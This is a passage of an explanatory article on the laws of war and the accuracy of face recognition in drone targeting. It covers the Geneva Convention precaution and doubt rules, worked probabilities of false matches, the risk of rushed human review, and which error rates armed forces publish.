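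Article 57, the rule on precautions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Whether a mistaken strike breaks this rule depends on what the attackers knew, what they could have found out and how much time they had. If a commander knows that the software performs badly on small faces, and the drone can safely wait for a clearer view, waiting is a feasible precaution. Using the software without knowing its error rate would be harder to defend if someone could have measured that rate beforehand.

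The law doesn't specify how much a commander has to understand about the software. Andersin argues that the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians may oblige states to keep their biometric data accurate and to train their systems on faces like those of the people they will scan. Viveros Álvarez (2024) argues in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that states should put such software through the same legal review as a new weapon, even if a person makes the final decision.

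Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in cases of doubt, but it doesn't set the level of doubt as a percentage. Viveros Álvarez notes that rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force, require "positive identification", which means reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate.

The chance that a match is correct depends partly on who else might be in the picture, so a false match rate of one in 10,000 doesn't make every match 99.99% certain. Suppose the software recognises the right man 70% of the time. If other intelligence gives an even chance that the man in view is the target, and the alternative is an unrelated stranger, a match makes it about 99.99% likely that he is the target. If the alternative is the target's brother, whom the software mistakes for him one time in ten, the figure is 87.5%. For a passer-by in a crowd of 100,000 that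 contains one target, it is only about 6.5%.

Attackers must also weigh the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage. If there is a one-in-eight chance that the man is the target's brother, treating the match as certain overstates the advantage and understates the civilian harm.

The Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits coercing protected civilians to obtain information from them. The Lieber Institute piece argues that this prohibition could cover forced face scans at checkpoints, if a face counts as information. Soldiers reportedly used gunfire to make people move through the checkpoints in Gaza.

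### Face matching, phone signals and soldiers' judgement

Supporters of face recognition can point out that armed forces already choose targets using weaker evidence, such as phone signals. A signal locates only the phone, which its owner may have lent to someone or left with his family. Human Rights Watch considers phone data too inaccurate to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. People in war zones often change phones, and the war in Gaza damaged the phone network and cut off the electricity needed to charge phones.

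Soldiers also misjudge people. Andersin cites an experiment in which US cadets were quicker to decide to shoot when they saw Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and on small faces it can be far more accurate than untrained people. Several legal scholars therefore think face recognition could help armed forces distinguish fighters from civilians. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise says that machine learning in general could in theory help analysts combine several sources into a more accurate picture of a target.

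The argument is most convincing when a face match is an extra condition for a strike that would otherwise go ahead. Suppose phone data lead to 100 planned strikes, and in ten of them the person with the phone isn't the target. Before striking, the drone must match the person's face to the target's, using software that misses half the people it should recognise. Only about 45 of the 90 correct strikes go ahead, but far fewer bystanders die because the check stops almost all of the ten mistaken strikes, except where the person with the phone is a close relative of the target.

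The benefit of checking a target's face before a strike depends on commanders accepting that the check will reject some real targets. If they lower the match threshold to recover those targets, more mistaken strikes will also pass the check. Commanders may also approve strikes they would otherwise have rejected, because a face match makes the evidence look stronger. And if the phone used to locate the target belongs to someone who was never a fighter, a correct match only confirms that the strike will kill that person.

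Critics reply that nobody has shown how well the software works in a war. Edward Santow, a specialist in responsible technology at the University of Technology Sydney, told Newsweek that accuracy can be poor with large databases and in imperfect light, conditions that are almost always present in a conflict. Accuracy may also differ between groups of people. Part of Andersin's evidence for this comes from a study of software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task. The British tests of face matching are more relevant, but they compared white, Asian and Black people, so the results don't show how often the software would confuse two Palestinian men.

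Opponents will also adapt. Fighters can easily cover their faces, and simple disguises such as snoods and goggles have worked against some software. This could put civilians who leave their faces uncovered at greater risk, because a larger share of the system's matches would then be wrong. Fighters might also try to make the system identify someone else.

Speed may weaken the human checks. Andersin quotes an Israeli official who said in 2023 that reviewing a target had once taken hours and now took minutes. RUSI describes reports of checks lasting under a minute, and suggests that the likely reasons are tired analysts, pressure to approve targets and excessive trust in software. Critics at a Washington hearing in September raised the same concern about military AI in general (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Viveros Álvarez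 adds that even a small error rate can endanger thousands of civilians if software proposes targets fast enough.

There is some evidence about whether AI has made targeting safer, although it isn't about face recognition. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American use of military AI in Somalia. Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm had increased after its introduction. Other changes in the fighting could have contributed to the increase.

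On this evidence, the argument for face recognition is much stronger when operators have a clear view of one known target and use the software to call off mistaken strikes. That argument doesn't apply to searching a crowd for anyone on a list.

### Which error rates are public

There is no public error rate for any face recognition system that an armed force is known to have used in the field. The 90% figure for Lavender is about identifying members of armed groups, not face recognition. The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software for the police, and BRIAR is a research programme. The American count of 1,700 people captured or killed doesn't show how many of them were misidentified.

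Viveros Álvarez notes that armed forces often refuse to publish details of their systems on grounds of national security. They have a reason to hide some results, since a table showing which scarves and camera angles defeat the software would help an enemy evade it. But the share of bystanders the software wrongly matches to its target list would be much less useful to someone trying to hide. An armed force could measure that share by flying its drones over volunteers who aren't on the list, including relatives of people who are, and could publish the result while keeping its miss rates secret.
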